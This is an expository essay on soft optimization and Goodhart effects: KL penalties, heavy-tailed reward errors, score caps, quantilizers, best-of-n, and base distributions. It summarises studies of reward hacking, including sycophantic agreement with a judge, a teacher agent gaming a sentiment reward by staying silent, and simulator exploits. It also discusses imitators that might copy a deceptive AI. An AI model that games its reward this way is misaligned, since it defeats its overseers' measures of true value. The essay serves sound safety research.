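Suppose c is 10. The table compares a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is exp(−t).

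| Score t | New probability of scoring above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, adding 10 points this way always takes about 10 units of divergence, because scores above a million are so improbable that making them happen at all requires a large divergence. With the heavy tail, the required divergence falls toward zero. The planner behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally picks a plan with an extremely high score. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a plainer account of the same result on the Alignment Forum, points out that an observer could have trouble telling such a system from the base model.

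True value doesn't improve in these cases if it is light-tailed under the base distribution, because another of the theorems shows that a tiny divergence can then change its average only by a tiny amount. The average score goes to infinity while average true value stays about where it started. These results don't require the error to be independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues extend them to systems that build their outputs step by step, as language models do, provided that each step has a predictable effect and the score depends only on the finished output.

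"Catastrophic" is slightly misleading here, because the planner only ends up no better than the base distribution. The extreme plans that worry Byrnes and Yudkowsky are far worse than that. The theorem does not show that the planner avoids them, because it assumes that true value is light-tailed, which excludes rare plans of enormous harm. According to the Alignment Forum post, if true value is heavy-tailed, its average could even go to minus infinity.

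If the space of plans is infinite and the scores have a heavy upper tail, Boltzmann selection is undefined, because Z is infinite for every positive β, and no distribution maximizes the penalized score. With a finite list of plans, Z is finite, but the few highest-scoring plans can account for most of it.

Kwa and colleagues don't think the bad outcome is inevitable. Many distributions besides the ones they construct do well on the penalized score, and training might find some in which divergence and true value both rise. They are more worried about systems that adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed target, as some RLHF systems do. Such a system can raise its score within the target by making its rare exploits more severe and offsetting the added divergence with lower-quality ordinary outputs.

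### When light tails help, and when they don't

Light-tailed errors can avoid this problem. If true value and error are independent and normally distributed, Boltzmann selection raises the average of each by β times its variance, so part of every increase in score is an increase in true value. Kwa and colleagues prove a more general version: if error and true value are light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, then average true value goes to infinity as the penalty approaches zero.

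They find a similar split for a rule that draws plans from the base distribution but accepts only those scoring above a threshold, which is the best-behaved satisficer of the previous section. When errors are independent, raising the threshold brings average true value back to the base average if the errors are heavy-tailed, and increases it without limit if they are sufficiently light-tailed.

The independence condition matters as much as the tail condition. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value is normally distributed and the detector is right on average for plans of every quality. The detector makes large, normally distributed errors on mediocre plans and none on very good or very bad ones. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to mediocre plans, so selecting for a high score does not improve true value.

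A concept detector would probably violate independence in a worse way, because its errors should be largest on extreme plans, which are also the worst ones. Kwa and colleagues use dependence to explain the over-optimization that researchers have measured in language models whose reward models seem to have light tails.

Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and found that two open reward models' scores for them were consistent with light tails, though one result for random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score very highly. A chatbot that used the best text they found 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.026, but its divergence from its starting point would be 13.35 because the text is so improbable.

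That is reassuring for chatbots, but it may not hold for a planner acting in the world. The Alignment Forum post predicts that heavy tails will be much more common in open-ended settings. For instance, exploits of physics simulators can produce values thousands of times higher than normal, and an agent rewarded for wealth might gamble on a tiny chance of hacking its bank account.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches a parallel result and distinguishes a weak form of the law, where optimizing the measure becomes useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent. If they are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting ever higher scores still raises the goal without limit, even when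 the two are correlated.

They also construct a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. Selecting for the score then drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is less heavy, because of how the example ties large errors to poor outcomes. So the weight of the tail alone does not determine how much damage selection does.

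### Changing the penalty or correcting the detector

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, keep the idea of a penalty but replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that charge more for large amplifications. The exponential then disappears from the solution. Setting aside the case where the allowed divergence is so generous that the planner can simply maximize, the best rule is

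p(x) proportional to b(x) · (s(x) − t)^(1/(α−1)) for scores above t, and zero below

where α, which is greater than 1, sets the type of Rényi divergence, and t depends on how much divergence the designers allow. At α = 2 amplification grows in a straight line with the score. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average score finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores.

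In the example, taking α = 2 and t = 0 gives a good plan 36% of the time and an extreme one 0.14% of the time. This is much better than Boltzmann selection at β = 0.5, which gives 25% and 45%, but the average true value is still only about 1.0, below the base distribution's 1.3. The theorem limits how far the score can rise but doesn't limit how much harm a high-scoring plan can do. The Alignment Forum post suggests going further and capping the amplification itself, as a quantilizer does.

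Zhang and colleagues also tested their penalty on a small language model. They made its rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to powers as high as 10, which leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. Under the KL penalty, the relationship between the training reward and the score from a stronger reward model became erratic, and higher-order Rényi penalties made it smoother. Because the ranking stayed the same, the experiment also shows how much the KL penalty depends on the numerical scale of the scores, and the scores of a concept detector trained to recognize flourishing have no natural scale.

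Another response is to correct the detector before relying on it. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this with a language model answering trivia questions after the user had endorsed a wrong answer. The model could give only the right answer or the user's, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. Exact Boltzmann weighting at β = 4 raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge on 256 answers sampled from the original model left the error rate above 33%, because almost all of those answers were right and so revealed few of the judge's mistakes. When the researchers instead sampled from a distribution that favors answers the weighting might make more likely, 256 corrections lowered the error rate to 2.1%.

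For a concept detector, this suggests that people should label the plans the planner would choose under optimization pressure, not typical ones. In the example, someone checking plans drawn from the base distribution would see an extreme one only once in 10,000. But the theory behind the method assumes that the judge is already close to the truth, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say typically can't be verified. People would also have to recognize an extreme plan as bad. Combining several reward models can help as well. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found that a KL penalty alone had to be 20 times as heavy as one paired with an ensemble, and that it reduced performance.

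### Would it help to bound the detector's output?

If enormous scores cause the trouble, designers can bound the scores. When every score lies between a minimum L and a maximum U, no plan's amplification can exceed exp(β · (U − L)). This rules out heavy tails and gives designers a limit they can calculate.

The bound is only useful if β is small for the given range of scores. Shrinking the scores from a range of 0 to 20 to a range of 0 to 1 doesn't restrict the planner if β is also multiplied by 20, because the two changes cancel exactly. Designers would be tempted to raise β like this, since with a small β the planner would hardly respond to the detector.

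*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes an example with five possible outputs, where all scores and true values lie between 0 and 1. The scoring function overrates two rare, poor outputs. As β rises from zero, average true value climbs from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at β = 20. With a different scoring function that overrates the most common output, average true value falls from the start. The paper also gives a general limit of M · √(KL/2) on how much the average error can change when errors lie within a range of width M. This limit can be very loose. For the planner at β = 0.1, it allows a change of about 70, but the real change is 0.55.

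As with a satisficer's upper limit, designers would have to know where to put the cap on scores. If they cap scores at 5 in the example with 10,000 plans, extreme plans tie with good ones. The average true value is then 2.35 at β = 0.5, and as β grows it approaches 3.995, the same as for a satisficer that samples acceptable plans in proportion to their base probability. A cap of 10 is too high, because the average is −2.7 even at β = 0.5, and with a large enough β the planner chooses an extreme plan almost every time.

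An alternative is a smooth ceiling, as in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The method subtracts the score of a reference answer and passes the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly near zero and levels off toward 1. With an ordinary plan as the reference, the example's scores become 0.5 for ordinary plans, 0.982 for good ones and almost exactly 1 for extreme ones. This keeps a large gap between ordinary and good plans but leaves very little between good and extreme ones. At β = 10, the average true value is 3.6. Extreme plans still score slightly higher than good ones, so they become more common than good ones once β passes about 384.

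The method did well in training. Fu and colleagues tuned a small language model, Gemma2-2B, and had another model compare its answers from before and after tuning. After adjusting for length, the tuned model won 70.8% of comparisons when trained with the sigmoid and 0.1% with the raw reward. A lower fixed ceiling on the reward also helped. But clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their mean gave a win rate of zero, possibly because the mean, and with it the ceiling, rises as the model learns to exploit the reward.

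Fu and colleagues think much of this success comes from stabilizing the critic, a network that some training methods use to predict future reward. The sigmoid helped less with a method that has no critic, so limiting amplification may not be the main cause. A planner that applies the Boltzmann formula directly would not get the benefit of a more stable critic.

The limit also has to apply to each plan's score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues show that capping the average score instead makes things worse. Once the average is near its cap, the system gains almost nothing by raising it further, so it does best by reducing its divergence to almost zero. Heavy-tailed errors let it do that while keeping the average high.

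They also warn that a bound can create errors. An agent that trades stocks should care about huge gains and losses, and clipping its rewards would teach it to ignore them. For a planner guided by human flourishing, a low upper bound would give excellent and merely good futures the same score, and a lower bound could do the same for setbacks and disasters.

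## What does quantilization guarantee?

A quantilizer caps amplification directly, whatever scores the detector gives. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method in 2015. A quantilizer ranks plans by score and chooses at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, so with q = 0.1 it chooses from the top tenth. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, suggests a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer would then act partly like a person and partly like a maximizer. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the idea more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

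### Choosing from the top fraction

The fraction q is a share of base probability, not of the number of plans. In the example with 10,000 plans, extreme plans make up 90% of the list, but they don't fill the top tenth by base probability. The quantilizer accepts plans from the highest score down until their base probabilities add up to 0.1. The extreme plans contribute 0.0001 and the good plans 0.0999, which happen to add up to exactly 0.1. It then chooses among the accepted plans in proportion to their base probabilities.

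Usually the cutoff will fall in the middle of a group of plans with the same score. Let H(x) be the total base probability of the plans that score higher than x, and T(x) the total for the plans that score the same as x, including x itself. The quantilizer chooses x with probability

- b(x)/q, if H(x) + T(x) ≤ q
- 0, if H(x) ≥ q
- (b(x)/T(x)) · (q − H(x))/q, otherwise

The last line covers plans at the cutoff. For example, with q = 0.5, the extreme and good plans account for 0.1 of the base probability. That leaves 0.4 for the ordinary plans, whose total base probability is 0.9. The quantilizer picks an ordinary plan with probability 0.4/0.5, or 80%, divided among the ordinary plans in proportion to their base probabilities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) treats ties this way. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey,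 2019) instead orders tied plans arbitrarily and gives the leftover probability to the single plan at the cutoff. The guarantees hold for both versions.

At q = 1 the quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the plans with nonzero base probability.

At q = 0.1, a quantilizer makes the same choices as the best-behaved satisficer in the example, which accepts any plan scoring at least 5 and samples in proportion to base probability. But if someone sets the satisficer's threshold slightly too high, it accepts only extreme plans. The quantilizer lowers its threshold until the accepted plans together have a tenth of the base probability, so extreme plans can't dominate the selection unless they are common in the base distribution.

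A planner usually can't list every plan, but it can approximate a quantilizer by sampling:

1. Draw N plans from the base distribution.
2. Score each one.
3. Rank them from highest to lowest.
4. Pick one at random from the top qN.

This version keeps the cap on amplification exactly. On average, plan x appears N · b(x) times among the N proposals, and the planner picks any one copy with probability at most 1/(qN). The chance of choosing x is therefore at most b(x)/q. With a small sample, the cap still holds, but the chosen plan is worse on average because the sample may contain too few good plans to fill the top places. In the example, picking from the top 100 of 1,000 proposals gives an average true value of about 3.8, compared with 4.0 for the exact rule. Drawing only ten proposals and taking the best gives 2.6.

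### The bound on expected cost

Let c(x) be some cost of plan x that the detector misses. It can be any cost at all, provided that it is never negative. The main guarantee then takes six short steps:

1. A plan above the cutoff has probability b(x)/q, so its amplification is exactly 1/q.
2. A plan below the cutoff has an amplification of 0.
3. A plan at the cutoff has an amplification of (q − H(x)) / (q · T(x)). This case arises only when H(x) + T(x) is greater than q, which makes q − H(x) smaller than T(x). The amplification is therefore less than 1/q.
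4. So A(x) ≤ 1/q for every plan.
5. Multiplying both sides by b(x) · c(x), which is never negative, gives b(x) · A(x) · c(x) ≤ b(x) · c(x) / q.
6. Adding this up over all plans gives the expected cost under the quantilizer on the left, and 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution on the right.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 has at most a hundred times. The proof uses no information about which plans are costly or how the detector goes wrong, so the bound would hold even if an adversary had trained the detector.

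We can apply the bound to the example by defining a plan's cost as its score minus its true value. The cost is 0 for ordinary and good plans, because the detector scores them correctly, and 1,020 for extreme ones.

| q | Chance of a good plan | Chance of an extreme plan | Expected cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0.102 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 0.02% | 0.204 | 1.6 |
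| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.02 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 2.04 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 1% | 10.2 | −5.05 |
| 0.001 | 90.0% | 10% | 102 | −95.5 |

At q = 0.1 the expected cost is 1.02, exactly ten times the base distribution's 0.102. The bound is tight here because every costly plan lies above the cutoff and so becomes ten times as likely to be chosen. If the detector had given half of the extreme plans very low scores, the quantilizer would never choose those, and the expected cost would rise only about fivefold.

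Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 replaces ordinary plans with good ones. Below 0.1 there are no ordinary plans left, so lowering q further only makes extreme plans more likely. The quantilizer does worse than the base distribution once q falls below about 0.027.

### No other rule guarantees more

Other rules can also cap amplification, but Taylor's optimality theorem shows that none of them gets a higher expected score with the same guaranteed limit on expected harm.

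Suppose designers want a selection rule whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, whatever the cost function is. The rule must then keep every plan's amplification at or below 1/q. To see why, suppose it amplified some plan x\* by more than 1/q, and let the cost be 1/b(x\*) for that plan and 0 for all others. The expected cost would be 1 under the base distribution, but under the rule it would equal the amplification of x\*, which is more than 1/q. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score under this cap by giving the top plan as much probability as the cap allows, then the next plan, and so on until the probability runs out.

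The theorem assumes a severe kind of ignorance. Designers know that the average cost under the base distribution is at most some number k, and they know nothing about where the cost lies. In the worst case it all lies on the plans that the rule amplifies most. A quantilizer's average true value is then at least

(average score under the quantilizer) − k/q

and Carey's restatement of the theorem says that no rule with the same maximum amplification can promise more. In the example, the average score at q = 0.1 is 5.015 and k/q is 1.02. The guaranteed value is 3.995, which is also the actual value.

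Carey points out that some ways of combining a score with imitation have no guarantee. Suppose a planner always picks the plan with the highest weighted sum of score and log base probability. If plans form a continuum, any single plan has a base probability of zero, so its amplification is infinite, and it could have an unlimited cost without affecting k. A planner in that setting must randomize to get any guarantee.

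Designers who know more than the theorem assumes may be able to do better. In the 2023 LessWrong post *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, Alex Altair asked why a quantilizer shouldn't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or simply take the 99th-percentile action every time. In the example, sampling between those percentiles would exclude every extreme plan and give an average of 5. But designers would have to know that the worst errors are at the very top. If the errors could be anywhere, skipping the top 1% gives up the highest-scoring plans and multiplies the probabilities of the others by up to 11.1 instead of 10. One person replied to Altair that someone who knew how true values and errors were distributed could calculate the best percentile and always take the action there. However, the best percentile is sometimes very sensitive to small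 mistakes about those distributions.

### Why an absurdly high score gains nothing

A quantilizer uses scores only to rank plans. If the detector gave extreme plans a score of 20 million instead of 20, the chance of choosing one at q = 0.1 would still be 0.1%. Under Boltzmann selection with β = 0.5, that chance would rise from 45% to nearly 100%.

The cap on amplification also rules out the construction of Kwa and colleagues, which must make very rare, very high-scoring plans enormously more likely. The Rényi penalties of Zhang and colleagues give a rule that approaches a quantilizer as α grows, because its exponent 1/(α − 1) shrinks to zero and every plan above the cutoff gets the same amplification.

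A quantilizer uses only the ranking of plans. This suits a concept detector, whose scores have no natural scale. But it ignores how far apart the scores are, so a plan that scores 10 gets no more amplification than one that scores 5 if both are above the cutoff. A small error that lifts a bad plan above the cutoff can therefore do as much harm as a huge one. If extreme plans scored 5.1, Boltzmann selection with β = 0.5 would choose one 0.05% of the time. A quantilizer would still choose one 0.1% of the time at q = 0.1, and 1% of the time at q = 0.01.

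### Best-of-n and softmax over ranks

Many language model developers use a simpler rule called *best-of-n*, which draws n outputs from a base model and returns the one with the highest score. This is the sampled quantilizer with a top group of only one output, so its amplification can't exceed n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each output when no two scores tie. If F(x) is the chance that one draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the chance that it scores lower, best-of-n returns x with probability

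F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ

The difference between F(x) and F⁻(x) is b(x), and raising two numbers between 0 and 1 to the nth power widens the gap between them by a factor of at most n, which gives the same cap. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds the Rényi divergence of order α for best-of-n. As α grows, the bound approaches log n, which also corresponds to a maximum amplification of n.

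Beirami and colleagues also corrected many papers' use of log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. They prove that the formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n is, while the formula keeps growing.

A third rule is the rank-based version of Boltzmann selection from Matrenok and colleagues, where an output's rank is the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher. For any detector with continuous scores, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z is always (exp(β) − 1)/β. The top plan's amplification is therefore β/(1 − exp(−β)), which is nearly β once β reaches about 5. Because the exponential depends on rank instead of the raw score, β limits amplification as n and 1/q do.

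With q = 0.1, n = 10 and β = 10, all three rules have a maximum amplification of about 10. The table shows how each rule distributes this amplification. Ties in the example are broken at random.

| | Quantilizer | Best-of-n | Softmax over ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification of the top plan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Amplification at the 95th percentile | 10 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Amplification at the 80th percentile | 0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
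| Amplification at the 50th percentile | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Average percentile of the chosen plan | 95 | 91 | 90 |
| Average true value in the example | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Each rule picks an extreme plan about 0.1% of the time. The quantilizer achieves more at the same risk because it picks only from the top tenth of plans, whereas the other two rules still pick many ordinary ones.

The last two columns are nearly the same, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that brings them even closer. This rule, "Best-of-Poisson", takes the best of a random number of samples, which is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. When ranks replace scores, its choices have a KL divergence from the base at most 0.007 above that of the exact softmax with the same average rank. A planner could therefore approximate softmax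 over ranks very closely by drawing a few proposals and taking the best, without estimating any ranks.

Khalaf and colleagues compare the weakness of best-of-n to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. With more samples, the winner is more likely to have been chosen because of a scoring error. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* explains that applying the Boltzmann formula to the n samples prevents a single overestimated score from deciding the outcome.

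*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes changing the scores instead, by subtracting a penalty that should be small for typical outputs and large for unusual ones. In the example, a penalty of more than 19 points would rank the extreme plans below the ordinary ones, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then never choose them. Designers could use both methods, since the cost bound holds for any set of scores. But the penalty requires a way to recognize unusual plans, while a quantilizer only has to sample from the base distribution.

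### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with a few bits of choice?

A planner that takes the best of 1/q proposals makes a choice that can be specified in log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits at q = 0.01. Some people therefore object that a quantilizer is really a maximizer with a limit on how much it can output.

The objection is that a quantilizer is equivalent to a maximizer with restricted output. Suppose a pseudo-random generator draws a numbered list of plans from the base distribution. A plan from the top fraction q will almost certainly appear within a small multiple of 1/q entries, so a maximizer that can output log₂(1/q) bits, plus a few more, can give that plan's number and do at least as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, suppose the base distribution consists of random computer programs, in which any strategy that takes n bits to write down has a probability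 of at least 2^−(n+c) for some constant c. A quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) must then choose a strategy that scores at least as well as the best n-bit one. AI safety researchers have long considered controlling a powerful maximizer by restricting its output, and many found the idea unsatisfactory. If the two designs are equivalent, those researchers should be equally dissatisfied with quantilizers.

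The usual reply is that what the bits select among depends on the base distribution. Suppose people operate a robot by joystick and make coffee half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 that samples from an accurate imitation of them will make coffee reliably, using two bits to choose among human attempts. If the base distribution is random motor commands instead, nearly every sample leaves the robot twitching on the floor. The quantilizer would then need a tiny q to make any coffee, and a q that small would allow it to do almost anything else. A quantilizer and a maximizer with two bits of output may also differ internally even when their outputs match. The maximizer still searches for the best possible result, and might get around the two-bit limit by exploiting its own hardware.

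I think the reply succeeds against the claim that quantilizers are useless, but the objection does show how little selection they provide. 

Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a language model prompted to write as a good person carrying out a task. Quantilizing the model's answers gains log₂(1/q) bits of selection but takes about 1/q samples, so 20 bits would take about a million samples. Jermyn suspects that a bigger model would be a better use of the computing power. More selection is also more dangerous, because with enough samples the model may imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a good person. Taylor had suggested avoiding this tradeoff with "targeted impact", which requires low impact only within a restricted domain, but Jermyn couldn't see how it led to a different rule.

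A commenter answered that, on tasks that need only light filtering, quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate anyone. They don't have to be safer than the model they sample from.

### How might designers set q?

The guaranteed value, average score minus k/q, can guide the choice of q. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) works through the cases. If all plans score about the same, moving away from the base distribution adds risk without benefit, so q should be 1. If k is zero, the planner can safely maximize among plans with nonzero base probability. For any positive k, maximizing makes sense only if the average score rises faster than 1/q as q shrinks, which Carey considers pathological. An intermediate q is best when some fairly common plans score much higher than average. If the guarantee is negative for every q, the planner should do nothing, provided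 that doing nothing is harmless.

In the example, q = 0.1 gives the best guarantee for any k between 0.0015 and 0.40, so a rough estimate of k is enough to choose q. The range is this wide because there is a sharp gap in score between good and ordinary plans. If k is above 0.40, q = 1 gives the best guarantee, which means ignoring the detector.

Even a rough estimate could be hard to get. Suppose people examine 1,000 plans from the base distribution and find no extreme ones, which would happen about 90% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, this rules out only rates above 0.3%. If the harm from each extreme plan is 1,020, k could still be as high as 3, and a cautious designer would have to ignore the detector. Getting the upper estimate of k below 0.40 would take about 7,600 plans with no extreme ones. The designer would also need some idea of how bad an extreme plan can be, which they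 can't learn from a sample that contains none.

Khalaf and colleagues tune their rules on outputs whose true quality is known. They describe a common pattern in which true quality rises to a peak and then falls as selection gets stronger, and their HedgeTune algorithm searches for that peak. Designers could tune q the same way if they had a trustworthy judge of plans, but then the planner would hardly need the concept detector.

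*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that a moderate amount of selection is useful. In its model, a sufficiently capable maximizer causes a catastrophe unless its goal took an astronomical number of bits to specify. A maximizer that would cause a catastrophe would do better to ignore its goal, but an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can do better by using the same imperfect goal than by ignoring it. This result, known in the paper as "Goldilocks' Law", supports using some selection but doesn't establish how much would be safe for a real planner.

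### What the cost bound leaves open

The bound limits expected cost relative to the base distribution, but it does not rule out catastrophe. At q = 0.1, the planner in the example still picks an extreme plan once in every thousand choices on average, and the risk accumulates if it chooses repeatedly. If one of those plans would kill everyone, the designers have accepted up to ten times the risk of human extinction from sampling the base distribution. Whether that is tolerable depends on the base distribution, which the theorem takes as given.

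The bound also depends on costs never being negative. Suppose one plan in a thousand has a hidden harm of 1,000 and another one in a thousand has a hidden benefit of 1,000, so the average hidden cost under the base distribution is zero. If all of the harmful plans and none of the beneficial ones are in the top tenth by score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes the harm ten times as likely and loses the benefit. Its average hidden cost is then 10, which exceeds the supposed bound of ten times zero.

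Carey extends the theory to cases like this. If hidden benefits can't exceed B, quantilization still has a guarantee, but it is lower by B · (1 − q)/q, which is 9B at q = 0.1. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or sampling from the base distribution, never from a quantilizer in between. If neither is limited, only sampling from the base distribution has a guarantee.

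In the 2019 post, Carey thought this last case was the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because even ordinary actions can have complicated effects far into the future. The original guarantee might fit narrower tasks, where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and people have stated or demonstrated everything that matters. Carey was unsure whether any task important enough to reduce the overall risk from AI would meet those conditions.

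## How much of the safety comes from the base distribution?

The cost bound is the base distribution's expected cost multiplied by 1/q, so it is useless if that cost is already large. A common objection is that anyone who has a base distribution safe enough for quantilization has already solved most of the problem, and that the theorem doesn't help anyone find one.

Suppose the planner in the example gives all 10,000 plans the same base probability. Extreme plans then have 90% of the probability and fill the top tenth, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always picks an extreme plan. With the original base distribution, it picks an extreme plan once in a thousand choices. The theorem still holds for the uniform base, but its bound rules nothing out, because the bound is ten times the base's expected cost of 918, or 9,180, and no plan in the example costs more than 1,020.

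The other rules depend on the base distribution in the same way:

| Rule | Chance of an extreme plan, original base | Chance of an extreme plan, uniform base |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the base distribution | 0.01% | 90% |
| Boltzmann selection with base weights, β = 0.1 | 0.06% | 98% |
| Satisficer with a threshold of 5, sampling by base probability | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 100% |
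| Maximizer | 100% | 100% |

The objection is only partly right, because a maximizer picks an extreme plan from either base (last row). A good base distribution therefore gives no protection without a limit on amplification. Both are necessary, but the limit is easier to get. Programmers can set it with one number, whereas nobody knows how to write down a distribution in which extreme plans are rare and useful ones are common.

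Supporters of quantilization acknowledge this. MIRI warned in its announcement that the method "depends strongly" on the choice of base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to open problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely to be fine, even if nobody has inspected any of them. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where such trusted heaps come from. *Explained simply quantilizers*, written for beginners, assumes that the quantilizer will choose among many mild actions and very few extreme ones.

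### What could serve as the base distribution?

The simplest base distribution chooses every action uniformly at random, so the probability of any sequence can be calculated exactly. Benjamin Kolb's project plan *Scalable Soft Optimization* mentions uniform distributions as an option for some reinforcement learning tasks. But in the real world, a random sequence of actions is almost never a useful plan. If a task requires one specific series of 20 keystrokes on a 30-key keyboard, random typing produces it about once in 3.5 × 10²⁹ attempts.

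A base distribution of random typing rarely does harm. But a planner that samples from it needs a tiny q to get useful plans, and nothing about random typing makes harmful plans rarer than useful ones. A harmful shortcut may even be more common. With 30 equally likely keys, a shortcut that takes ten fewer keystrokes than the intended method is about 590 trillion times as likely. People couldn't discover this by inspecting samples from the base distribution, because they would see only gibberish.

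Human plans are a more natural choice of base distribution, and the one Taylor's work suggests. MIRI gives the example of an AI that has to reduce cancer and could do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. People rarely attempt this, so the plan would have a low base probability even if it scored well. Carey explains the reasoning in terms of a teacher, who may leave a requirement out of the explicit goal but should then demonstrate it.

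With this base, useful plans are as common as they are among people. In the 2023 LessWrong post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen suggests thinking of a quantilizer with q = 0.001 as roughly as intelligent as one person in a thousand, though he warns against trusting this intuition too much. Harmful plans are also as common as they are among people, who sometimes commit fraud and start wars. A plan that is harmless when one person follows it may be dangerous when thousands of copies of an AI follow it.

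People can inspect a record of human behavior, but the record may be small. Carey and a student volunteer spent about four hours producing 3,835 demonstrations for a simulated hopping robot. The top 1% is 38 demonstrations, and people can learn little from a record of this size about behavior that occurs less than once in several thousand attempts.

A record also shows only what somebody did, while a quantilizer needs the probabilities of what they might have done instead. A learned imitator has to supply these. If it predicts people very accurately, it may give nearly all the probability to one plan, leaving the quantilizer little else to choose from. If it is less accurate, the other plans may reflect its mistakes. Designers could get a wider range of plans by varying the imagined circumstances, for example by listing the person's options in a different order or supposing that a random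 word had just crossed their mind. The argument for this is that people often don't choose a plan because they didn't think of it, not because they judged it bad. But some variations make choices worse, since an imitator that slightly changes the imagined temperature may decide badly about whether to wear a jacket.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that even an ideal imitator has a serious weakness in new situations. Their imitator considers every computable theory of how a person behaves and gives more weight to theories with shorter programs. The argument works as follows:

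1. Take any theory that fits the person's behavior so far, and some event that has never happened.
2. Construct a second theory that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then predicts that the person will pursue the AI's goal almost optimally.
3. The second program needs only Δ extra bits, mainly to describe the event and the goal. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
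4. The two theories have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data changes this ratio.

When the event happens, the imitator must give the near-optimal behavior a probability of at least about 2^−Δ, even if the real person would never act that way. More data helps only because the simplest events gradually stop being new, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

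Their main criticism is of the KL penalty. If the imitator gives a terrible policy a probability of one in a million, an agent allowed a total KL divergence of 13.8 nats can follow it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would follow it at most once in 100,000 times, but one with q set to one in a million might always follow it.

A generative model trained on human text or video is a practical version of an imitator, and Kolb's plan proposes using language models that have only been pretrained. Useful plans might be common in this base distribution. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that other researchers have found that standard language models produce good answers to many standard tasks often enough for repeated sampling to help. But human text includes thrillers and villains' speeches, so extreme plans could be more common in it than in human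 conduct.

Cohen and colleagues tested the language model Mixtral as a base. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it when the student, played by Mixtral, wrote something with positive sentiment. They capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20. With the cap at 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because after those Mixtral also assigned a high probability to further silence.

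The agent with a limit of 10 did this less consistently. Still, a divergence of 10 corresponds to behavior that the base model shows about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training data are silent like this even that often. So simple, inhuman behavior may be much more likely from a model than from people. Someone sampling from the model may never notice, because the behavior stays rare until something selects for it.

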